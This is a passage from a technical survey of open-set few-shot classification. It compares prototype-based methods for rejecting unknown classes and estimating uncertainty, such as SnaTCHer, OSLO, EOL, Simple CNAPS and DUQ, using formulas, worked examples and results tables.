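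Fitting the negative to the task seems to matter more. When Song and colleagues used the same extra vectors for every task instead of fitting new ones, 5-shot AUROC was at best 75.90%, compared with 77.48%, and accuracy on known classes fell by more than eight points. Some systems still share one negative. *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2024) learns a single open-set prototype, intended for all tasks, as a starting point for later tuning. *Few-shot Unknown Class Discovery of Hyperspectral Images with Prototype Learning and Clustering* (2025) adds one extra output to its classifier and gives all unknown training classes the same label.

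An extra prototype can also do harm. Berti and colleagues found that it was hard to learn for video and badly lowered one model's accuracy on known actions. *FSP-DETR* (2025), a system that detects parasite eggs, averages the known-class and background prototypes to get its unknown prototype. On unknown species, its average recall was 0.74 but its average precision was only 0.02, so it found most of the new eggs among a much larger number of false alarms.

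## Can unknowns be detected without training on stand-ins for them?

Most of the rejection losses and negative prototypes need pseudo-unknowns, which may not resemble the inputs a system later has to reject. The simplest alternative is to use a plain prototypical network and score each input by its distance from the prototypes. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it detects unknowns better than this baseline.

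### Swapping a prototype for the query

Jeong and colleagues designed their method, SnaTCHer, for few-shot classifiers such as FEAT, which adjust the prototypes to each task. A classifier of this kind passes the whole set of prototypes through a learned transformation $T$, which makes the classes easier to tell apart. SnaTCHer uses the same transformation to judge a query:

1. The classifier predicts a class for the query as usual.
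2. SnaTCHer removes that class's prototype from the set and puts the query's embedding in its place.
3. It applies $T$ to both the original set and the altered set.
4. It measures how far each transformed prototype has moved between the two sets and adds up the distances. If the total is above a threshold, it rejects the query.

If the query belongs to the predicted class, its embedding should be close to the prototype it replaces, so the transformed set should hardly change. Training $T$ requires only known classes. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a term that pulls each class's examples together after the transformation.

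If $T$ leaves its input unchanged, only one point moves, and the score is the distance from the query to its prototype. If $T$ subtracts the average prototype from every point, all the points move, but with $N$ classes the total movement is always $2(1-1/N)$ times that distance, so the queries rank in the same order. The swap can therefore help only if $T$ does more than shift the set.

One of the transformations that Jeong and colleagues tried centres each dimension and divides it by the spread of the prototypes in that dimension. Suppose there are three prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (8, −1), and the classifier assigns the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the first class. Both are at distance 1 from its prototype, so the minimum-distance score can't separate them. If we leave out the learned constants, replacing that prototype with (1, 0) moves the transformed set by a total of 0.23, while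 replacing it with (0, 1) moves the set by 1.41. The second change is larger because the known classes differ little in the second dimension, which makes a step of 1 in that direction unusual.

The table gives AUROC on tieredImageNet for five transformations. "Distance" is the distance from the query to its predicted class's transformed prototype.

| Transformation | 1-shot, distance | 1-shot, swap | 5-shot, distance | 5-shot, swap |
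|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 72.40% | 72.40% | 79.22% | 79.22% |
| DeepSets (pooling over the set) | 65.75% | 68.21% | 75.24% | 75.63% |
| Rescaling each dimension | 61.89% | 71.22% | 67.93% | 79.39% |
| FEAT (attention) | 69.36% | 74.28% | 77.63% | 82.02% |
| TaskNorm (mixed normalisation) | 69.72% | 74.84% | 74.91% | 82.03% |
| LTN (their own normalisation) | 69.80% | 74.95% | 76.22% | 80.81% |

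The best results, 74.95% and 82.03%, are 14 and 17 points above the plain network scored by probability, but only 2.6 and 2.8 points above the same network scored by distance.

Within one adjusted network, the swap adds more, about five points for FEAT in 1-shot tests and seven for TaskNorm in 5-shot tests. Much of that gain only makes up for a loss, because the distance score does worse after every transformation in the table than on the plain network. But the adjusted prototypes label known queries more accurately, with FEAT, for example, raising 1-shot accuracy from 68.26% to 70.52%. With the swap, a system can have this extra accuracy and still reject unknowns slightly better than the plain network does.

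A later comparison found even less of an advantage. Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, reran the FEAT version of SnaTCHer on miniImageNet and got 70.10% for 1-shot and 76.57% for 5-shot. A nearest-neighbour score, based on a query's distance from the support examples, got 70.86% and 76.22%. Over five 1-shot test set-ups, three of them on datasets unlike the training data, SnaTCHer averaged 0.2 points below the nearest-neighbour score.

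SnaTCHer did best when the unknown queries came from a different dataset. With known classes from tieredImageNet and unknown birds from CUB, the TaskNorm version reached 84.95% in 1-shot tests and 91.83% in 5-shot tests.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that unknown inputs are easier to detect when they come from a different dataset than the known classes, but their results support this only when the known classes are general images and the unknowns are birds. When the known classes were birds, the 5-shot AUROC was lower for general images (70.63%) than for other birds (72.04%).

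### An accept-or-reject rule for each class

An ordinary classifier decides which known class a query resembles most, so its answer depends on which other classes are in the task. *One-Class Meta-Learning* (Kozerawski and Turk, 2021) gives each class its own rule, which accepts or rejects a query without regard to the other classes. Such a rule also works when only one class is known.

They propose two kinds of rule. Meta-BCE adds a second branch $h$ to the encoder and accepts queries within a fixed distance of the class's prototype in that branch's embedding space. The probability that query $\mathbf{x}$ belongs to class $k$ is

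$$p_k(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(d(h(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_k)+t\big)}$$

where training sets the constant $t$. If $t$ is −3, the probability is 0.88 at distance 1, 0.5 at distance 3 and 0.12 at distance 5. The cut-off is the same for every class, so the branch has to learn an embedding in which one radius suits them all.

The other rule, OCML, has no common radius. A small network $g$ turns the class's prototype into a weight vector, which defines a linear classifier for that class alone:

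$$p_k(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\mathbf{w}_k^\top f(\mathbf{x}))},\qquad \mathbf{w}_k=g(\mathbf{c}_k)$$

Training compares each query with every class in its episode, with a target of 1 for the query's own class and 0 for the others. Kozerawski and Turk therefore don't need to set any classes aside as unknown, but the other classes in the episode partly serve as stand-ins. For example, the pugs in an episode are negative examples for the Newfoundland rule.

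The system should reject a query only if every class's rule rejects it, so the rejection score is $1-\max_k p_k(\mathbf{x})$. The printed formula instead takes the largest rejection probability, which would reject a pug because the Newfoundland rule rejects it. If at least one rule accepts the query, the ordinary classifier chooses the label. The rules are an addition to that classifier, so closed-set accuracy doesn't change.

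The table compares the two rules on tieredImageNet, with a single threshold fixed during training. F1 here covers the known classes and counts accepted unknown queries as errors.

| Classifier and rejection rule | 1-shot F1 | 1-shot AUROC | 5-shot F1 | 5-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, four blocks, threshold | 0.011 | 57.6% | 0.302 | 61.5% |
| with Meta-BCE | 0.339 | 62.3% | 0.495 | 67.2% |
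| with OCML | 0.299 | 65.9% | 0.509 | 72.7% |
| FEAT, ResNet-12, threshold | 0.463 | 69.7% | 0.545 | 76.8% |
| with Meta-BCE | 0.308 | 59.2% | 0.570 | 63.6% |
| with OCML | 0.478 | 61.0% | 0.577 | 65.7% |

With the small encoder, the fixed threshold rejects almost every query in 1-shot tests, and both rules do much better. With FEAT and a ResNet-12, OCML makes slightly better decisions than the threshold but ranks queries much worse, with AUROC 9 points lower in 1-shot tests and 11 points lower in 5-shot tests. OCML's advantage there comes from a more suitable cut-off, so anyone who can choose a threshold on validation tasks may do better with the original score.

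Kozerawski and Turk emphasise a different measure, normalised accuracy, on which OCML raises FEAT's 5-shot result from 67.91% to 77.96%. Half of this measure, as they define it, seems to be the share of rejected queries that are truly unknown. A system can score well on that half while failing to reject many unknown queries, which may explain why the gain in F1 is much smaller.

### Why using the whole batch can backfire

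The tests so far score each query separately, although queries usually come in batches of 75 or 150. A transductive method uses the whole unlabelled batch before labelling any query. A prototype computed from one labelled pug may be badly placed, but 15 unlabelled pugs in the batch show where the cluster is.

Ordinary transductive methods assume that every query belongs to a known class. TIM, which OSTIM extends with an outlier prototype, favours confident predictions for every query. If the batch includes Labradors, TIM makes their labels confident too, and the probability score then can't separate them from the pugs. Boudiaf and colleagues point out in their OSTIM paper that unknown queries often start where the gradient of the entropy is steepest, so TIM pushes them towards confident predictions first.

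Detection of unknowns gets much worse even though accuracy improves. LaplacianShot, which encourages neighbouring queries to take the same label, reached 75.66% accuracy in 1-shot tests on tieredImageNet with half the queries unknown. SimpleShot, which labels each query separately, reached 70.27%. But LaplacianShot's AUROC was only 57.82%, compared with 69.78% for SimpleShot. Boudiaf and colleagues suspect that accuracy stays high because these methods adjust few parameters, which limits how far unknown queries can distort the classifier.

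### An inlier score for every query

Their solution, OSLO, estimates how likely each query is to be known and gives the doubtful ones less weight. Write $\mathbf{z}_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $q_{ik}$ for the share of it that the method assigns to class $k$, and $\xi_i$ for its inlier score, between 0 and 1. Support examples have an inlier score of 1 and belong wholly to their own class. OSLO chooses the remaining scores, the shares and the prototypes $\mathbf{c}_k$ to maximise

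$$-\frac12\sum_i\xi_i\sum_k q_{ik}\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{queries}}\big[\lambda_q H(q_i)+\lambda_\xi H(\xi_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the log-likelihood of the usual Gaussian mixture, up to constants, with each image weighted by its inlier score. $H$ is the entropy, and the second sum keeps the shares and scores from going straight to 0 or 1. Without it, the best solution would give every query a score of zero.

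There is no formula for the best values of everything at once, but there is one for each group of variables when the others are fixed. OSLO goes through three updates repeatedly:

$$\xi_i=\sigma\Big(-\frac{1}{2\lambda_\xi}\sum_k q_{ik}\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2\Big)$$

$$q_{ik}\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\xi_i}{2\lambda_q}\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2\Big)$$

$$\mathbf{c}_k=\frac{\sum_i\xi_i q_{ik}\mathbf{z}_i}{\sum_i\xi_i q_{ik}}$$

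Here $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The first two updates apply only to queries. A distant query gets a low inlier score, which spreads its shares evenly over the classes and gives it almost no weight in the prototypes. Because the constants are left out here, no query can score above 0.5, so none counts for more than half as much as a support example.

Suppose classes A and B have one support example each, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the batch contains one query at (1, 0) and another at (1, 4). The mixture assigns 98% of each query to A. If both queries count fully, A's prototype moves to (0.66, 1.33), a third of the way up to the distant query. With both $\lambda$ set to 1, OSLO gives the nearby query an inlier score of 0.36 and the distant one 0.0002, and the prototype moves to (0.23, 0.00).

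On tieredImageNet, OSLO reached an AUROC of 79.06% in 1-shot tests and 86.92% in 5-shot tests, compared with 73.97% and 80.22% for the nearest-neighbour score. Its accuracy on known queries, 76.64% and 86.35%, was also slightly above LaplacianShot's. OSLO improves on simple distance scores by much more than SnaTCHer does, and it works on a frozen encoder without special training. The next table shows where these gains come from in 1-shot tests on miniImageNet.

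| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First inlier scores, before further updates | 66.63% | 71.76% |
| Updates that ignore the inlier scores | 69.42% | 64.97% |
| Full method | 71.73% | 74.92% |

Ignoring the inlier scores lowers AUROC by ten points, because the prototypes then drift towards the unknown queries. The first inlier score, which is little more than a distance, accounts for most of the result. The joint updates add 3.2 points of AUROC and 5.1 points of accuracy.

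Better prototypes can't solve the whole problem, because even the mean of all a class's images is sometimes closer to an image from another class than to one of its own. In an appendix, Boudiaf and colleagues measured how often this happens. With a ResNet-12 trained on miniImageNet, it happened in 0.89% of comparisons for training classes and 5.56% for test classes. When the classes were types of aircraft and the encoders were trained on ImageNet, the figure was between 17% and 22%. These rates are for one class mean at a time, and in a task with five known classes, an unknown query could be too close to any of the five.

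### Correcting for the share of unknown queries

*EOL* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2024) revisits OSTIM, which favors spreading queries over its categories. This causes trouble when a single category has to hold all the unknown queries. A standard test batch has 15 queries from each of five known classes and 75 unknown queries, so spreading the 150 queries evenly over six categories would put only 25 in the unknown category.

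EOL makes three changes:

- It takes the unknown category out of the softmax. A separate formula estimates the probability that a query is known, using the same log-sum-exp of similarities as the energy score. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, so that more similar queries look less likely to be known.)
- It weights the known and unknown parts of the loss by a setting $b$, which reflects the expected share of unknown queries.
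- It learns a scale and a shift for each class's similarities while it fits the batch.

In balanced 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, EOL reached an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 83.8% for OSTIM, 82.6% for OSLO and 76.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. With uneven mixtures of known and unknown queries, the three transductive methods lost about two to three points each, while the nearest-neighbour score stayed at 76.2%.

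The averages don't show how much EOL depends on having many unknown queries. The precision column below gives the share of rejections that are correct when the threshold is low enough to reject 90% of the unknown queries.

| Share of unknown queries | AUROC | Precision at 90% recall | Precision if everything is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.88% | 27.06% | 20% |
| 50% | 87.35% | 73.10% | 50% |
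| 80% | 89.75% | 94.20% | 80% |

When a fifth of the queries are unknown, EOL's lead over the nearest-neighbour score is less than two points, and nearly three of every four rejections at that threshold are wrong. The best value of $b$ also changed with the share of unknown queries, from about 0.3 at 20% to 0.7 at 80%. A user doesn't know that share in advance, and Ochal and colleagues leave estimating $b$ from the batch to future work.

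### When queries arrive one at a time

A chatbot that answers each message as it arrives can still use OSLO's first inlier score, but the prototype updates can then only pull a prototype towards the message being judged. In Boudiaf and colleagues' smallest test, with one query per known class and five unknown queries, OSLO performed close to the simple baseline. OSLO improved as the batch grew, and it was the only transductive method they tested that got better at detecting unknown queries with larger batches.

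Results also depend on how varied the unknown queries are. In a test batch they normally come from five classes, which may form their own clusters. When Boudiaf and colleagues drew them from all the remaining test classes, OSLO's AUROC fell but was still the best of the methods compared. A real stream of irrelevant messages is probably closer to this more varied setup. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier evaluation work that papers should state clearly when they assume balanced batches without unknown classes.

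Assuming a batch is natural for the folder of dog photographs and for a satellite image, since all the pictures or pixels are there from the start. *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (Pereira, dos Santos and Najman, 2026) classifies the pixels of images with up to hundreds of colour bands. The method first trains an encoder on the image itself without labels, then groups neighbouring pixels into small regions and links the regions in a graph. It spreads labels through the graph from a few labelled pixels, and a further step picks out pixels that fit none of the known classes. On three datasets, the results matched or beat those of fully supervised methods. The encoder has an advantage over a chatbot's because its unlabelled training data already includes the unknown classes.

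### Density within an episode

A distance score treats a gap of 2 the same in crowded and sparse parts of the embedding space. *Density-Aware Prototypical Network for Few-Shot Relation Classification* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares the density around each query with the density around its neighbours. The task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence. If the known relations are "contains" and "founded by", the system should reject "Einstein was born in 1879".

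D-Proto finds the nearest neighbours of a query among all the support and query embeddings in the episode. The density at a point is roughly one divided by its average distance to its neighbours. A query's outlier factor is the average density at its neighbours divided by its own density. If a query is on average 4 away from its neighbours and they are on average 2 away from theirs, the factor is 2, which suggests an outlier.

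Five examples per class are few for estimating density, so D-Proto adds each class's prototype to the set, along with the five means obtained by leaving out one example at a time. It then divides the query's squared distance to the nearest prototype by its squared distance to the farthest, and multiplies the outlier factor by the result.

D-Proto does train on stand-ins, with one loss that pushes sentences with other relations away from the known ones. The method hardly depends on that loss, since removing it lowered average accuracy only from 84.62% to 83.90%, counting rejection as a sixth class. O-Proto, which relies on stand-ins much more, reached 80.58% in the same tests. D-Proto's accuracy also changed little with the share of unknown sentences, falling from 85.76% when 15% were unknown to 83.30% when half were.

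The density score contributes less than the method's name suggests. Removing the distance ratio lowers accuracy to 78.06%, below O-Proto's, while removing the added means lowers it only to 82.89%. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy for the ratio alone, so it is unclear how much density adds to the ratio, which needs only the query and the prototypes.

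## How can a prototype express uncertainty?

A query can get a high rejection score because it is ambiguous, like the close-up of black fur, because its class is unknown, like the Labrador's, or because a prototype is badly placed. If the pug prototype comes from a single unusual pug, an ordinary pug may lie far from it. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the input itself and epistemic when it comes from what the model hasn't learned. The badly placed prototype and the missing class both cause epistemic uncertainty, but labelling more pugs would fix only the prototype.

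### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, an experimenter sorts the queries into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of queries in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

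Suppose a classifier labels 60 queries with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%), and labels another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still give uninformative probabilities. In a 5-way task, a classifier that gives every class 20% for every query is right a fifth of the time, so its ECE is zero. The Brier score penalises this. It adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. This classifier scores 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8, while a perfect one scores 0.

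Good calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee good rejection of unknown ones. If a prototypical network is overconfident, dividing all its squared distances by a constant can fix its calibration. But this doesn't change how queries rank by distance to their nearest prototype, so the AUROC for rejecting queries by that distance stays the same. A softmax over the known classes also can't be calibrated on unknown queries. Every label it gives them is wrong, so its confidence should be zero, but with five classes the highest probability is always at least 20%.

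### The effect of having few examples

The factor that Cao and colleagues used to explain the effect of shots on accuracy also matters for choosing a rejection threshold. Suppose a class is Gaussian in one dimension, with variance $s^2$. A prototype $c$ averaged from $K$ examples has an independent error of its own, with variance $s^2/K$, so a new member $z$ differs from it with variance

$$\text{Var}(z-c)=s^2+\frac{s^2}{K}=s^2\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)$$

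The radius needed to accept 95% of a class's members depends on the number of examples. With five examples the variance is $1.2s^2$, and the required radius around the prototype is $1.96\sqrt{1.2}\,s=2.15s$. With one example the variance is $2s^2$, and the same radius accepts only 87% of members. Widening it to $2.77s$ restores the 95%, but with five examples that radius accepts 99% of members and more unknown queries than necessary.

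The mismatch grows with the number of dimensions. If the class spreads equally in ten dimensions, the radius that accepts 95% of members at five shots accepts about 64% at one shot. In 64 dimensions, the size of the original network's Omniglot embedding, the one-shot figure falls to about 10%. Real embeddings don't spread equally in every direction, so the actual drop is probably smaller, but a threshold chosen at five shots could still reject most queries from known classes at one shot.

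The remedy is to divide the squared distance by $1+1/K$, where $K$ is the number of examples in the class, before applying the threshold. In the chatbot, the divisor would be 1.33 for an intent with three example sentences and 1.07 for one with fifteen. The usual tests can't show any benefit from this, because every class in a task has the same number of examples. All the distances in the task are therefore divided by the same number, which doesn't change their order or the AUROC, which is computed separately for each task.

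The same correction makes the class probabilities less extreme. For example, if two classes have variance 1 and prototypes at 0 and 4, a query at 1 belongs to the nearer class with probability 0.98 when the prototypes are treated as exact. Allowing for error in the prototypes lowers this to 0.97 with five examples per class and 0.88 with one. The corrected probabilities are better calibrated for queries from known classes, but the softmax still cancels any distance the classes share, so the probabilities don't show when a query is far from both.

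### Predicting the noise in each example

The formula above treats all examples alike, although a blurred photograph says less about its class than a sharp one. Fort (2017), in *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot*, trained the encoder to output a precision $s_i$ along with each embedding $\mathbf{z}_i$. Precision is one divided by variance. In the simplest version it is a single number per image, and the prototype is a weighted mean:

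$$\mathbf{c}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\mathbf{z}_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad s_c=\sum_i s_i,\qquad d=\sqrt{s_c}\,\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}\|$$

Suppose two support examples lie at 0 and 6 with precisions 2 and 1. Weighting each example by its precision puts the prototype at 2 instead of at the unweighted mean of 3, and the class has precision 3, the sum of the two precisions.

The weighted mean makes sense, but the summed precision measures how accurately the examples locate the prototype, not how widely the class spreads. With five equally good examples, $s_c$ is five times as large as with one, so the distance to a query at the same spot is 2.24 times as large. By the variance formula, it should be only 1.29 times as large. In the one-dimensional example, if the predicted precisions matched the true spread, a threshold on Fort's distance that wrongly rejects 5% of class members at one shot would reject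 26% at five.

The gains in accuracy were tiny. In 20-way tests on Omniglot, the best version that predicts one precision per image reached 97.03% with one example per class and 99.17% with five. A plain network with an embedding of the same size reached 96.97% and 99.13%. Training with a few deliberately blurred images raised the five-example result to 99.29%. Fort takes this as a sign that the network had learned to use its precisions, but he gives no result for a plain network trained on blurred images, so the blurring may have helped as ordinary data augmentation.

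The predicted precisions don't clearly support Fort's explanation either. The network predicted the same value for most images. Fort writes that it gave damaged images less weight by predicting a higher $s$ for them, but in his formula a higher $s$ means more weight. He acknowledges that Omniglot's clean drawings were a poor test of the idea.

Scott, Ridgeway and Mozer (2019), in *Stochastic Prototype Embeddings*, keep the noise in an embedding separate from the spread of its class. Their encoder outputs a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each image, and training also sets a variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ for how far class members lie from their prototype. In one dimension, the variance of the prototype and the prototype itself are

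$$\sigma_c^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad c=\sigma_c^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

A new member of the class, whose own noise has variance $\sigma_q^2$, then has variance $\sigma_q^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2$ around the prototype. If no image is noisy, this reduces to $\sigma_\epsilon^2(1+1/K)$, the variance derived above.

For example, suppose a class has variance 1 and two support images, a clean one at 0 and a noisy one at 5 with noise variance 3. Their total variances are 1 and 4, so the clean image gets 80% of the weight and the prototype is at 1 instead of the unweighted mean, 2.5. The prototype's variance is 0.8, so a new clean member of the class has variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 around it.

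The method classifies a query by averaging the softmax over the places where the query's embedding might be. This average has no exact formula, so the program estimates it from random samples. Scott and colleagues kept the computation needed for training low by drawing the samples where the query's distribution overlaps that of its true class. One such sample per query worked better than 81 drawn from the query's distribution alone.

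They tested the method on Omniglot with an embedding of only two dimensions, and masked out parts of some images. The table gives accuracy.

| Test | Plain network | Stochastic prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, average of four settings | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Masked support images, 5-way 1-shot | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Masked support images, 5-way 5-shot | 65.9% | 73.9% |
| Masked support images, 20-way 5-shot | 31.7% | 41.6% |
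| Masked queries, average of four settings | 37.1% | 37.4% |

The method helps more with five support images than with one, because it can give badly masked images less weight only when there are others to rely on. It can't recover what is missing from a masked query. The benefit may be much smaller in practice, since both methods had similar accuracy, close to 100%, with a more usual 64-dimensional embedding.

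Scott and colleagues suggest that the predicted noise could also reveal out-of-distribution inputs. In an experiment with coloured L shapes, adding colour noise increased the predicted variance in the colour dimension but not in the orientation dimension, and shortening the legs of the L increased both. However, the training images included shapes with noisy colours and short legs, so the network had learned from similar inputs. They did not test whether the network predicts a high variance for an unknown class, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since an image of an unknown class can be sharp and free of noise.

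Predicted noise can make rejection harder. Suppose the system rejects a query when its squared distance divided by its variance is above 3.84, a threshold that accepts 95% of class members in one dimension. In the example above, the system rejects a clean query at distance 4, which scores 16/1.8 = 8.9. It accepts a blurred query at the same distance with noise variance 3, because the score falls to 16/4.8 = 3.3. The calculation is right, since the blurred query might belong to the class, but labelling it is still a bad idea. A system that predicts noise therefore also needs a limit on the noise itself, above which it requests a better picture.

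### Kalman updates

A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, combines estimates by the same kind of weighting. Belay, Bernardino and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Fault Detection in Combined Cycle Gas Turbines*, use one to steady the prototypes during training. In each episode $t$, the filter moves its running estimate $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ part of the way towards the new episode's prototype $\mathbf{c}_t$:

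$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}\leftarrow\hat{\mathbf{c}}+\frac{P}{P+r}\,(\mathbf{c}_t-\hat{\mathbf{c}})$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the running estimate and $r$ is the assumed noise in an episode's prototype. Each update shrinks $P$, and the filter adds a small constant $q$ to it before the next update because the encoder is still changing. With the paper's main settings, $q=0.001$ and $r=0.01$, the fraction settles at about 0.27, so each episode moves the running estimate roughly a quarter of the way toward that episode's prototype.

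In tests on simulated steam leaks in a gas turbine, the method reached 90.51% accuracy with four examples per class, compared with 85.57% for a plain network and 89.16% for a matching network. Its results also varied less between runs than the plain network's. But the two classes, leak and no leak, are the same in training and testing, and the method classifies test queries with the last prototype from training. This makes the comparison unequal, because that prototype draws on examples from many episodes, while the plain network's comes from four examples.

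This filter also doesn't account for noisy examples. Because $r$ is fixed, a misleading support set moves the prototype as far as a good one would. To weight individual examples, the filter could add them one at a time, with a larger $r$ for the noisier ones. If $q$ is zero and there is no prior estimate, this gives the same weighted mean as Scott and colleagues' method.

*Uncertainty Gates the Gradient* (2026) measures uncertainty by the spread of the support points instead of a predicted noise. The method labels points in 3D scans, including points from new classes with few labels. When the new classes' points lie far from their prototypes on average, it shrinks the part of each training step that could interfere with what the network learned about the old classes. Uncertainty is used here to protect the network from bad labels during training, not to reject queries.

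### Estimating the shape of a class

A class may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. PEELER predicts these widths with a second network, but one could also measure them from the support set. The difficulty is that the covariance of five embeddings is zero in all but four directions, so the distance formula, which divides by the variance, doesn't work for the rest. Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, solve this by blending the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each class with the covariance $\Sigma$ of all the support examples in the task:

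$$Q_k=\frac{K}{K+1}\,\Sigma_k+\frac{1}{K+1}\,\Sigma+\beta I$$

$$d_k(\mathbf{z})=\tfrac12(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k)^\top Q_k^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k)$$

The last term of $Q_k$ adds a small variance in every direction. When a class has only one example, $\Sigma_k$ is zero and the estimate relies on the task as a whole. As the number of examples grows, the estimate approaches the covariance of the class.

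Leaving out $\beta$, suppose a class has variance 1 in some direction and the whole support set, which includes the gaps between classes, has variance 9. The blend is 4.5 with one example, 2.33 with five and 1.73 with ten, while the variance of a new member around the prototype is 2, 1.2 and 1.1. The blend widens the accepted region when examples are few, as it should, but the amount depends on how far apart the other classes are rather than on the error in the prototype.

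Bateni and colleagues call the method Simple CNAPS, after an earlier system called CNAPS. Both adjust a pretrained ResNet-18 to each task, but CNAPS uses a further network to produce the classifier's weights. Average accuracy over 13 datasets was 65.9% for CNAPS, 69.6% when squared Euclidean distance to the class means replaced its classifier, and 72.2% with the blended covariances. More than half of the improvement came from going back to plain prototypes. The covariances added the other 2.6 points and helped even with about four examples per class. Snell and colleagues had found no benefit from class variances in 2017, so the blending or the stronger encoder may explain the benefit here.

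The results are questionable as probabilities because Bateni and colleagues leave out the factor in the Gaussian density that lowers the peak for wider classes. Suppose class A has its prototype at 0 and variance 1, and class B has its prototype at 4 and variance 4. For a query at 1.5, the full densities give A a probability of 59%. Without the factor, A gets 41% and the label changes to B. The omission does no harm if all the classes have the same covariance, and an encoder trained with this formula can partly adapt to it. Bateni and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear how well calibrated the method is or how well it rejects unknown queries.

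### Distance to a centroid as the uncertainty

None of the methods so far was designed mainly to reject inputs. The one by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, was. They call it DUQ, for deterministic uncertainty quantification, and it is for ordinary classifiers with many training images per class. Each class has a centroid $\mathbf{e}_c$ with $n$ dimensions and a learned matrix $W_c$, and its score is

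$$K_c(\mathbf{x})=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|W_c f(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{e}_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The network picks the class with the highest score, and the uncertainty is one minus that score.

The scores don't have to add up to one. If an input scores 0.01 for one class and 0.0001 for another, normalising them would give the first class 99%. DUQ keeps the 0.01, so the uncertainty is 0.99. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

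$$L=-\sum_c\big[y_c\log K_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An image therefore has to be close to its own centroid in absolute terms, which the softmax loss of a prototypical network doesn't require.

A large distance only helps if unfamiliar inputs land far from the centroids. To discourage the encoder from giving different inputs the same embedding, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty on the gradient of the scores with respect to the image:

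$$\lambda\Big(\Big\|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_c K_c\Big\|^2-1\Big)^2$$

If small changes to the image have no effect on the scores, the gradient is zero and the penalty is $\lambda$. The penalty also grows when the scores are too sensitive. The researchers admit they can't fully explain why the penalty works, since it affects sensitivity in only one direction at each point and the embeddings could still collapse in the others.

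The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing a network's own test images from those of another dataset. One pair of datasets is FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and the other is CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Method | Clothing against digits | Objects against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 86.1% | 93.3% |
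| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |

On everyday objects, a distance score without the penalty did worse than an ordinary softmax. Adding the penalty made up the difference but lowered accuracy on the known classes from 94.2% to 93.2%. The best penalty strength also depends on the data. The value used for everyday objects would have lowered the clothing result to 93.2%, below the result with no penalty.

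Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the penalty strength for everyday objects without using any unfamiliar images. They picked the value at which the uncertainty best separated right from wrong answers on the known classes, and found that DUQ then also detected the house numbers well. This is some evidence that better uncertainty on known classes can improve rejection. But the result concerns only how the scores rank inputs. The scores aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.6 in DUQ doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, and the researchers leave calibration to future work.

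They also explain why no method can learn which inputs to reject from the training data alone. Suppose two measurements follow standard Gaussians and the class depends only on the sign of the first. Whether the system should reject an input whose second measurement is 1,000 depends on what that measurement represents. The system should certainly reject the input if it is a medical reading, but is right to ignore the value if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will tend to ignore the second measurement.

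DUQ gives high uncertainty both to an input far from all centroids and to one halfway between two of them, so it can't separate unknown inputs from ambiguous ones. A later method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), uses a separate measure for each. As *probly* (2026) describes it, DDU fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and treats low density as a sign of an unknown input and high softmax entropy as a sign of an ambiguous one.

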